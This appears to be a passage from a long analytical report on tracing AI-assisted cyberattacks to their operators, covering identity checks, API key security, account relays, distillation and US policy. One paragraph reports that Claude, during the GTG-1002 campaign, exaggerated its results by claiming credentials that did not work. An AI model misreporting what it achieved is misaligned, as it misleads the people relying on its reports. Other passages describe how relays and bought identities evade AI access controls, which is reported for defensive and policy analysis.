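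There are good reasons to withhold some evidence. If Anthropic explains which mistake exposed a group, that group and others can avoid repeating it. Details can also identify victims or innocent people. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists in its biology cases because they might be harmed and it wasn't claiming that they intended harm. In the GTG-1002 case, Klein said Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology companies, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it.

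Sharing indicators privately helps the organizations that receive them, but not a hospital that was left out. Anthropic's 2026 report is more open and includes indicators for many cases, such as the websites and a server address behind the dating-app network. A potential victim can use these to check whether the same attackers have contacted its systems. They don't show who employed the attackers, so even a long list of addresses wouldn't have settled the argument about China.

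Anthropic could let an independent reviewer examine its GTG-1002 evidence in confidence, much as OpenAI let METR's investigators study the Hugging Face attack. Until one does, outsiders can reasonably consider Chinese state sponsorship plausible, perhaps likely, but they should present it as Anthropic's conclusion.

### What "high confidence" means

Intelligence agencies try to separate the probability of a conclusion from the quality of the evidence for it. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees US intelligence agencies, assigns a range to each probability word. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45 percent, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent and "very likely" means 80 to 95 percent. By these definitions, the hospital's investigators would have called a state actor unlikely after finding the relay. After the metadata match, they would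 have called it very likely if their estimate was 91 percent, but only likely if it was 67 or 77 percent.

British analysts use a slightly different scale, set out in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). An estimate of 42 percent would be "unlikely" in an American report but a "realistic possibility" in a British one, which sounds much more alarming. Investigators who use these words should say which scale they mean.

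Confidence describes how sound the basis for an estimate is. British analysts rate it high, moderate or low based on their information, how rigorously they examined it, and how complex or changeable the subject is. A person can have high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. In the hospital case, confidence in the state-actor estimate should be low, because a guess about planted metadata can move it from 91 to 67 percent.

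ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, to avoid confusing readers. The rule apparently hasn't prevented confusion. A 2019 study from the National Intelligence University, which the US government released in 2024, found that agencies used different criteria for the three confidence levels and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. It also pointed out that confidence and probability aren't fully independent, because it makes no sense to call an invasion almost certain while having low confidence in that judgment.

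Security companies have borrowed the terms. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language* says high confidence generally requires sound reasoning, consistent high-quality reporting from several sources and few gaps in the evidence. Anthropic rates many of its findings as high, medium or low confidence, but its September report doesn't define the levels. Readers therefore can't tell whether "high confidence" means that several independent sources agreed or that Anthropic found very strong evidence in its own logs.

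### Wording the finding

Investigators should answer each of the five questions from the start of the investigation separately, so that strong evidence for one answer isn't mistaken for evidence for another. Anthropic did this well in a case involving about 70 fake news websites. It traced them to LKM Company, a French digital advertising agency, but said it couldn't confirm which customers had ordered the articles. It saw signs that a customer might have a stake in the conflict between Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of Congo, but reported no evidence that any government was directing the work.

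Suppose the AI company in the hospital case has kept the agent's first request, and it lists the hospital's network addresses. The investigators might write:

1. **Credentials.** The AI company's logs show that the requests used the freight firm's key, a key belonging to the design studio and the consultancy's own account.

2. **Account holders.** The freight firm and the design studio are genuine businesses. The consultancy is a registered company whose director passed an identity check, but we don't know who ultimately owns it.

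3. **Actual user.** An agent on a machine rented by the consultancy's director very likely sent the requests in all three accounts. We have high confidence in this judgment because the same unpublished instruction appears on the machine and in the AI company's logs for each account. We found no evidence that anyone at the freight firm or the design studio took part.

4. **Sponsor.** The intruder likely worked for a state. We have low confidence in this judgment because it depends mainly on metadata that someone could have planted. A payment from the research institute, or a login from its network, would strengthen it. A ransom demand would make criminals more likely.

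5. **Human direction.** A person very likely chose the hospital as a target, because the agent's first request contained its network addresses. We have moderate confidence in this judgment, since another agent could have written that request.

In this finding, the investigators don't accuse the director, who may have rented the machine for somebody else. They also state what would change their minds, as ODNI recommends. A one-sentence summary for the hospital's managers would need to keep the word "likely", because without it a 77 percent estimate would become an accusation. The summary could read: "An agent on a machine rented by the consultancy's director very likely sent the requests, and the intruder likely worked for a state."

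The certainty a reader needs depends on what they plan to do. The freight firm should replace its key as soon as it suspects theft, because a false alarm wastes only an hour's work. A government that wants to impose sanctions needs to be much more certain who the sponsor is. Lin (2016), in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, adds that naming the party ultimately responsible raises legal and political questions as well as factual ones. For example, a government can't determine from logs, even perfect ones, how much control over a contractor makes a state responsible for the contractor's actions.

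### Using a record when the name is false

Investigators can learn a lot from an account even if they never identify its owner. Its timestamps can show when an attack began. Suppose the hospital first noticed the intruder on March 20, but the AI company's log has questions about the hospital's network from March 3. The hospital should then distrust any backup it made in between. Some attackers tamper with backups. Anthropic says the French-speaking hacktivist who used stolen keys tampered with one victim's backups, and that restoring them would have reinfected the victim's systems.

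A record can also link incidents. If the agent's instruction appears in requests about two other hospitals, all three hospitals can compare logs and look for the same intruder, whatever name is on the account. Anthropic connected the 70 fake news websites in a similar way, through shared hosting that led back to one operator's account.

Investigators can also warn victims without knowing who was responsible. Over ten days in September 2025, Anthropic worked out the extent of the GTG-1002 campaign, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organizations where it thought this appropriate. A target needs to know which systems the attackers reached and when, and it can cut off their access before anyone agrees on who they were.

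The warning should distinguish between what the model reported and what happened. In that campaign, Claude often exaggerated its results, reporting credentials that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries. If a log contains a claim that an agent obtained a hospital's administrator password, the hospital should change the password immediately, but it needs its own login records to find out whether the intruder used it to get in.

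Finally, investigators can use almost every item in the record to find someone else to ask. The freight firm can say where it stored its key, the company that hosts the relay's server can say who rents it, and a bank can say who holds the card used to pay for the consultancy's account. Investigators should ask all of them to preserve their records before asking for explanations, because some logs may be deleted within days.

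## Making the link harder to break: identity checks, key security and action against resellers

The hospital's investigators were lucky that the intruder left scripts behind, the agent repeated one instruction everywhere, and the AI company still had the agent's first request. AI companies and governments are now trying to make such cases depend less on luck. For investigators, a measure is useful mainly if it makes a customer record more likely to identify the actual user. Some measures don't do this but may still be worth having, for instance because they limit a victim's bill.

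### Checking passports and faces

In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. Qian calls Claude the first major consumer AI platform to check identities this thoroughly. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, individuals need the physical document and a phone with a camera, and anyone verifying an organization must supply details such as its legal name. An outside company, Persona, runs the checks.

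Certain uses of Claude can trigger an identity check, as can Anthropic's routine "platform integrity" reviews and other safety and compliance measures. These checks miss some of the people they are meant to catch. Qian wrote that the VPN connection she used from mainland China had not triggered a check, though this is only one person's experience.

An identity check helps investigators identify an account's holder much more than the person who sent the requests. In the hospital case, it led them to a real director they could interview. Anthropic says that it and Persona disclose verification data only when valid legal process requires it, so police could obtain the passport details. Repeating the check at unpredictable times would make it harder to rent out an account, because the owner would have to stay available.

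Counting verified accounts can exaggerate the benefit of identity checks. Suppose 1,000 people each have one account and send the same number of requests, and 800 of the accounts are registered under their users' real names. The AI company then checks everyone's identity. Forty of the honest users fail or refuse the check. Of the 200 users with false names, 50 give up, 50 pay someone to pass the check for them, and 100 switch to a relay that runs on ten accounts verified with other people's faces.

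The company now has 820 accounts, and 760 of them, or 93 percent, name the right person. But 910 people are still sending requests, so only 84 percent of requests come from the person on file, up from 80 percent. The 60 false records are also more convincing than before, because each contains a real passport.

OpenAI sometimes asks users for government ID and allows no exceptions, according to its page *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* Since 2025 it has also required organizations to verify themselves before using some advanced models through its API. At first, one person's ID could verify only one organization every 90 days. Under that limit, anyone who wanted 5,000 verified organizations within 90 days would need 5,000 people's IDs, so the rule hinders someone building a large pool of accounts more than it hinders one person with a borrowed passport.

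OpenAI also has trusted-access programs, which give vetted security professionals models that refuse fewer hacking-related requests. Honest users therefore benefit from giving their real names. But thieves also have more reason to steal a vetted user's login, so these programs need good key security too.

### Making a stolen key less useful

Identity checks would not have helped the freight firm, which was already a genuine customer. But the firm and the AI company could have limited what someone could do with a copy of its key.

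| Measure | What a thief could still do | What investigators gain |
|---|---|---|
| A key that expires after an hour | Use it at once, or stay on the owner's machine and copy each new one | A short list of people and programs that had the key in that hour |
| A key that works only from the owner's network addresses | Send requests through one of the owner's computers | A link to a network whose owner may have logs |
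| A separate key for each program or employee | Use whichever key they copied | The place where the leak probably happened |
| A daily spending limit | Stay below it, or spread requests over many keys | An early alert, while the AI company still has the text |
| Scanning public code for keys | Use the key before the owner cancels it | A dated record of the leak |

Restricting a key to certain network addresses does the most to connect requests with their real source. If the freight firm's key had worked only from its office, the hospital requests would have had to pass through the office network, and investigators could have looked there for an infected computer or a dishonest employee.

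Short-lived keys mainly reduce how long a thief can use them. A key copied at a random moment has, on average, half its lifetime left, which is six months for a one-year key and 30 minutes for a one-hour key. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who used one stolen key for three weeks would have needed about 500 one-hour keys to do the same.

Attackers can still do damage with a token that expires after an hour. Anthropic describes an intrusion in which attackers used a single stolen developer token to take full control of a victim's cloud environment in about three hours. Even if the token had expired after the first hour, they might already have created their own credentials.

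Key owners have an advantage over thieves in finding leaks because they can search their code before they publish it. Anthropic says the thief who searched 1.8 million Android apps used TruffleHog, a free program that the apps' developers could have run first.

Spending limits reduce the losses from theft but don't help identify the thief. With a limit of $1,000 a day, METR could have lost at most $21,000 in three weeks of theft, instead of the $600,000 it did lose.

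### Banning organizations instead of accounts

When an AI company bans one account, the user often moves to another. Alibaba switched to a second pool of accounts, and the platform that gave life scientists access to Claude returned within days. The NSA, CISA and the FBI say Chinese AI companies use software that switches routes automatically when an American company blocks one.

An AI company could instead wait until it has found all of a user's accounts, then close them together. Waiting lets the company collect more evidence and leaves the user without another account to switch to immediately. But it also gives an intruder more time to attack hospitals, so the delay is easier to justify for distillation than for break-ins.

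Banning a whole organization requires knowing which accounts belong to it. If the AI company had mistaken the freight firm for the attacker, it would have cut off forty employees while the intruder moved on to another key. Canceling the stolen key would have stopped the theft without cutting off the customer.

Organization-wide bans can also make records less accurate. Because OpenAI sells to Chinese companies' Singapore subsidiaries under their own names, it knows which company to ask about a suspicious request. Anthropic bars those subsidiaries, so any that still want Claude have to use other names. Anthropic may have good security reasons for refusing them, but it probably knows less about who is using its models as a result.

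### Sharing clues between companies

A user's mistake at one AI company can help other companies identify them. Suppose an intruder uses three companies and has an independent 10 percent chance of revealing their identity at each. If the companies share what they find, each one's chance of identifying the intruder rises from 10 percent to about 27 percent, because a mistake at any of the three is enough.

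Competition law makes AI companies cautious about sharing information with each other. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026) cites an April Bloomberg report that the companies were sharing little about distillation because they didn't know what antitrust guidance allowed. They were working through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

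According to Just Security, companies could probably defend exchanging narrow security information, such as the signs of a fake-account network. But cautious lawyers will slow them down until the government gives clearer guidance. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that antitrust law shouldn't prevent them from sharing cybersecurity information. Congress added legal protection the next year, in a law that was due to expire on September 30, 2026.

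Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one company lists the freight firm's key as hostile, others might close the firm's accounts too. A company that shares a warning should therefore state whether it suspects the customer or thinks someone stole the customer's key, and how confident it is.

### The White House memo and the distillation bill

The US government has concentrated on distillation. In a White House memo signed on April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios accused foreign actors of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to evade detection (quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*). Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) called the measures the first major US response to AI companies' complaints.

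According to Just Security, the memo commits the administration to telling AI companies about the tactics and actors it knows of, helping companies coordinate, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. None of these commitments obliges an AI company to find out who its customers are. Sharing information could still improve attributions, because intelligence agencies may know who runs a relay when the AI company sees only the relay's server.

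The agencies' September advisory did some of this by naming companies and describing their methods. Even so, lawmakers from both parties proposed a bill in October that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on distillation attacks (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

An earlier bill, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, deals more directly with false accounts. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on April 22. It would give the government 180 days to identify those responsible for extraction attacks, including "fraudulent account network providers". That term could cover many relays and account merchants. The government would publish a list of attackers and could impose sanctions on them.

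The bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate when Just Security described it, and it doesn't appear to have become law since. If it became law, the list would give investigators public names to compare with their own findings. The list would cover only cases connected with distillation, so someone who runs a relay for hackers and hobbyists might never appear on it.

So far the government has issued more accusations than penalties. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reported in mid-October that the government had not put any Chinese AI company on the Entity List over distillation. Organizations on this Commerce Department list need a license to receive certain US technology.

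A separate Commerce rule would extend such restrictions to affiliates of listed organizations, making the restrictions harder to avoid through a subsidiary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) suspends that rule through January 10, 2027.

### Laws that require companies to know their customers

Banks have to identify their customers by law, and the US government has considered similar rules for cloud computing. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules under which American cloud companies would verify foreign customers' identities. The department's proposal, published in January 2024 under President Biden, would also have made cloud companies require the same checks from their foreign resellers. The department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

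The 2024 proposal covered companies that rent out computing power for customers to run their own software. It didn't clearly cover companies that only sell answers from their own models. If the proposal had taken effect, investigators might have learned who rented the intruder's server, but probably not who opened an account with the AI company.

The closest thing to a customer-identification law now in force covers chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, restricts the supply of advanced chips to data centers abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or certain other countries. Data centers must investigate who directly and indirectly owns their customers. If the Singapore consultancy wanted to rent thousands of chips, the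 data center would have to trace the consultancy's ownership through the Malaysian holding company to the Chinese manufacturer.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure the government uses to compare chips. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license, until February 17, 2027. The public can comment on the rule until January 19.

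This rule won't affect a relay, which needs only an ordinary server and a supply of accounts. It also won't identify an intruder who runs a private copy of a model, because that takes far fewer than 760 chips.

AI companies are far from being able to apply a rule based on who their users are, as an episode in June 2026 showed. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026). The administration lifted the restriction nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards.

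Two months of selective photo-ID checks hadn't solved this problem. Anthropic had seen documents from only some users, and many acceptable documents, such as an American driver's license, don't prove citizenship. To obey a nationality rule, it would need to ask everyone for a passport or an equivalent document.

### Going after the resellers

Governments could also act against resellers. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Dagher, Xiao and Feldman, 2026) argues that the US government already has the tools to pursue relays that sell access to American models in China. It notes that these resellers advertise openly on GitHub, Taobao and Telegram and take payment through WeChat or Alipay.

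Just Security discusses two such tools, the Entity List and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president block a foreign party's property and transactions. Just Security suggests sanctioning the Chinese AI companies first and later the commercial relay operators and others who help those companies.

A relay in Beijing that takes yuan from Chinese customers may have little property in the United States for sanctions to block. Sanctions would work better against the businesses that supply it with foreign accounts, phone numbers and payment cards, because many of them depend on companies in the US or allied countries. Relays also advertise on GitHub, and its American owner, Microsoft, could remove the advertisements.

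The government would also have to know whom to sanction. Most of the relays Zhang and colleagues studied belonged to people who gave no verifiable identity, so officials would first have to find out who runs them. They might make more progress by demanding records from payment companies and server hosts. Those records would help investigators even if nobody imposed a penalty.

The Atlantic Council warns that lists of named companies go out of date because companies can easily change their corporate structure. Drawing on its research into spyware sellers, it recommends policies that cover the whole market, including subsidiaries and resellers.

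Qian says it is also illegal in China to offer AI services without registering them and passing a security assessment, so relays aren't technically allowed. Most small relays ignore the rule and go unpunished, though the risk grows with the size of the business. The Chinese government isn't especially motivated to stop its developers from using American models.

The registration rule may even make users harder to trace. Registering would give a relay an identifiable owner, but it would also reveal to the government that the relay resells foreign models without permission. Operators are safer staying small and anonymous, so investigators could have to find many small operators instead of a few large ones.

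### Do controls only breed evasion?

Qian argues that every control has created a trade in getting around it. Merchants responded to phone checks by supplying foreign numbers and to card checks by supplying payment cards. Recruiters pay people to pass live selfie checks, and criminals can use AI to make fake IDs and faces that get through some remote checks. When an AI company bans a relay's accounts, suppliers can set up a replacement within hours. In Qian's view, blocking access raises its cost, which makes evasion more profitable.

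According to the WIRED report *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic's Geolocation Restrictions*, people in China can generally reach ChatGPT with a VPN, a foreign phone number and an international payment method. Anthropic bans suspected Chinese users more aggressively than OpenAI does, and many report losing their accounts without warning. Relays give professional users steadier access.

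If bans drive people from their own accounts to relays, Anthropic knows less about them. A programmer who uses a personal account through a VPN leaves one continuous history, but a relay would spread the same activity across strangers' accounts. Michael Aciman, an Anthropic spokesperson, told WIRED that the company also works to detect and disrupt relays.

But a control can be useful even if some people get past it. Suppose each verified identity costs a relay $30, about the highest price paid for iris scans on the Worldcoin black market, and each account lasts ten days before a ban. If the relay sends six requests a day through each account, as Moonshot did when it forwarded its customers' requests, the identity adds 50 cents to the cost of each request. At 860 requests a day per account, the rate during Alibaba's busiest period, it adds about a third of a cent.

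Identity checks cost the most for users who spread their requests across many accounts, which also makes these users hard to detect. To save money, they would have to send more requests through each account, where a volume limit could catch them, so the two controls work better together than either does alone.

Large companies could probably pay anyway. Buying identities for all 5,380 of Moonshot's accounts would cost about $161,000 at this price. A small reseller might not be able to afford it. At the lowest relay prices, about two cents per dollar of usage, a reseller would need to sell $1,500 of usage from each account to pay for the identity.

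Checks also create witnesses, since anyone a recruiter pays could later talk to investigators. An email address and a disposable phone number leave none.

Public data doesn't show how much the April checks achieved. Qian's article, written after they began, gives a usual relay price of one yuan per dollar of usage, roughly 86 percent below the official rate, but nobody appears to have published comparable prices from before and after. Relays may also have kept prices low by using up accounts they had opened earlier, or by selling their customers' conversations to cover higher costs. The price of a newly verified account would be a better measure, and AI companies could track it in the markets where merchants sell these accounts.

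Access from China clearly continued. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in early June, people there immediately posted their impressions of it, according to WIRED. In July, a White House official accused Moonshot of secretly distilling Fable to build its Kimi K3 model (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Not counting the shutdown, Fable had been available for only about four weeks by then. The three US agencies repeated the accusation in September, though they may have relied on the same evidence.

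Anthropic also reported far more distillation in September than in February, which makes it hard to argue that the April checks stopped organized users. The checks may still have had some effect, because the total might have been higher without them, and Anthropic may have become better at finding this traffic.

Some evidence suggests that pressure can work. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reported in November that Chinese developers were in serious trouble as the US government and American AI companies cracked down on methods the developers had long relied on. The government also restricted remote access to chips that month, so the report can't show how much of the trouble came from closing accounts.

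Anthropic has also tried to make distillation less rewarding. Zhou describes a feature called "preserved thinking", which limits how much users can edit a conversation's history and so makes Claude's reasoning harder to extract. This doesn't help identify anyone, but if copying Claude becomes less profitable, fewer people will pay for false accounts to do it.

The evidence so far modestly supports identity checks. They probably improve the records of ordinary customers and raise costs for small resellers, but a large company or a determined intruder can still pay to get through. Restricting where a key works seems a better option for business customers, because it needs no new personal data and gives investigators a specific network to examine.

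### What the controls cost everyone else

Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* (2026) notes that the face templates Persona collects count as biometric data. Anthropic says it uses verification data only to confirm who people are. Even if it keeps that promise, thieves would want a collection of passport and face data. Data leaked from one company's identity checks could help criminals pass the checks at another company.

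An AI company that checks only some users holds fewer identity documents that could be stolen. Checking everyone would close the gap that Qian used, but the company would then hold many more documents. It could reduce the danger by deleting the images soon after each check and keeping only the name and result, although investigators might then be unable to examine a suspected forgery.

Identity checks will shut out some honest users. Anthropic allows several attempts and says most failures are due to problems such as a blurry photo, which people can fix. People without an acceptable document will find it harder to pass. Others, such as an exile who wants help writing about their government's secret police, have good reasons to stay anonymous.

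Rules against distillation can also catch legitimate customers. CNAS (2026) points out that developers use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models, and that OpenAI has offered tools for it. A business doing authorized distillation might send thousands of similar prompts, much as a company copying Claude would. AI companies should ask such a customer for an explanation before banning it.

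Users can also avoid these controls by downloading an open-weight model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. Developers can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products.

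The report attributes this mainly to low prices, good performance and the freedom to customize, so there is little reason to think identity checks have caused much of it so far. The checks could matter more to criminals, who value privacy and now have capable alternatives. According to the committees, an American AI developer found in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview, a model that had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Removing the Zhipu model's safeguards would cost a few thousand dollars in computing.

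In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. The committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the attacker reached the model through DeepSeek's own service, DeepSeek may have a customer record, but South Korean investigators would need help from DeepSeek or the Chinese government to see it. If the attacker downloaded the model and ran it privately, no AI company has a record of the requests, however strictly it checks its customers.
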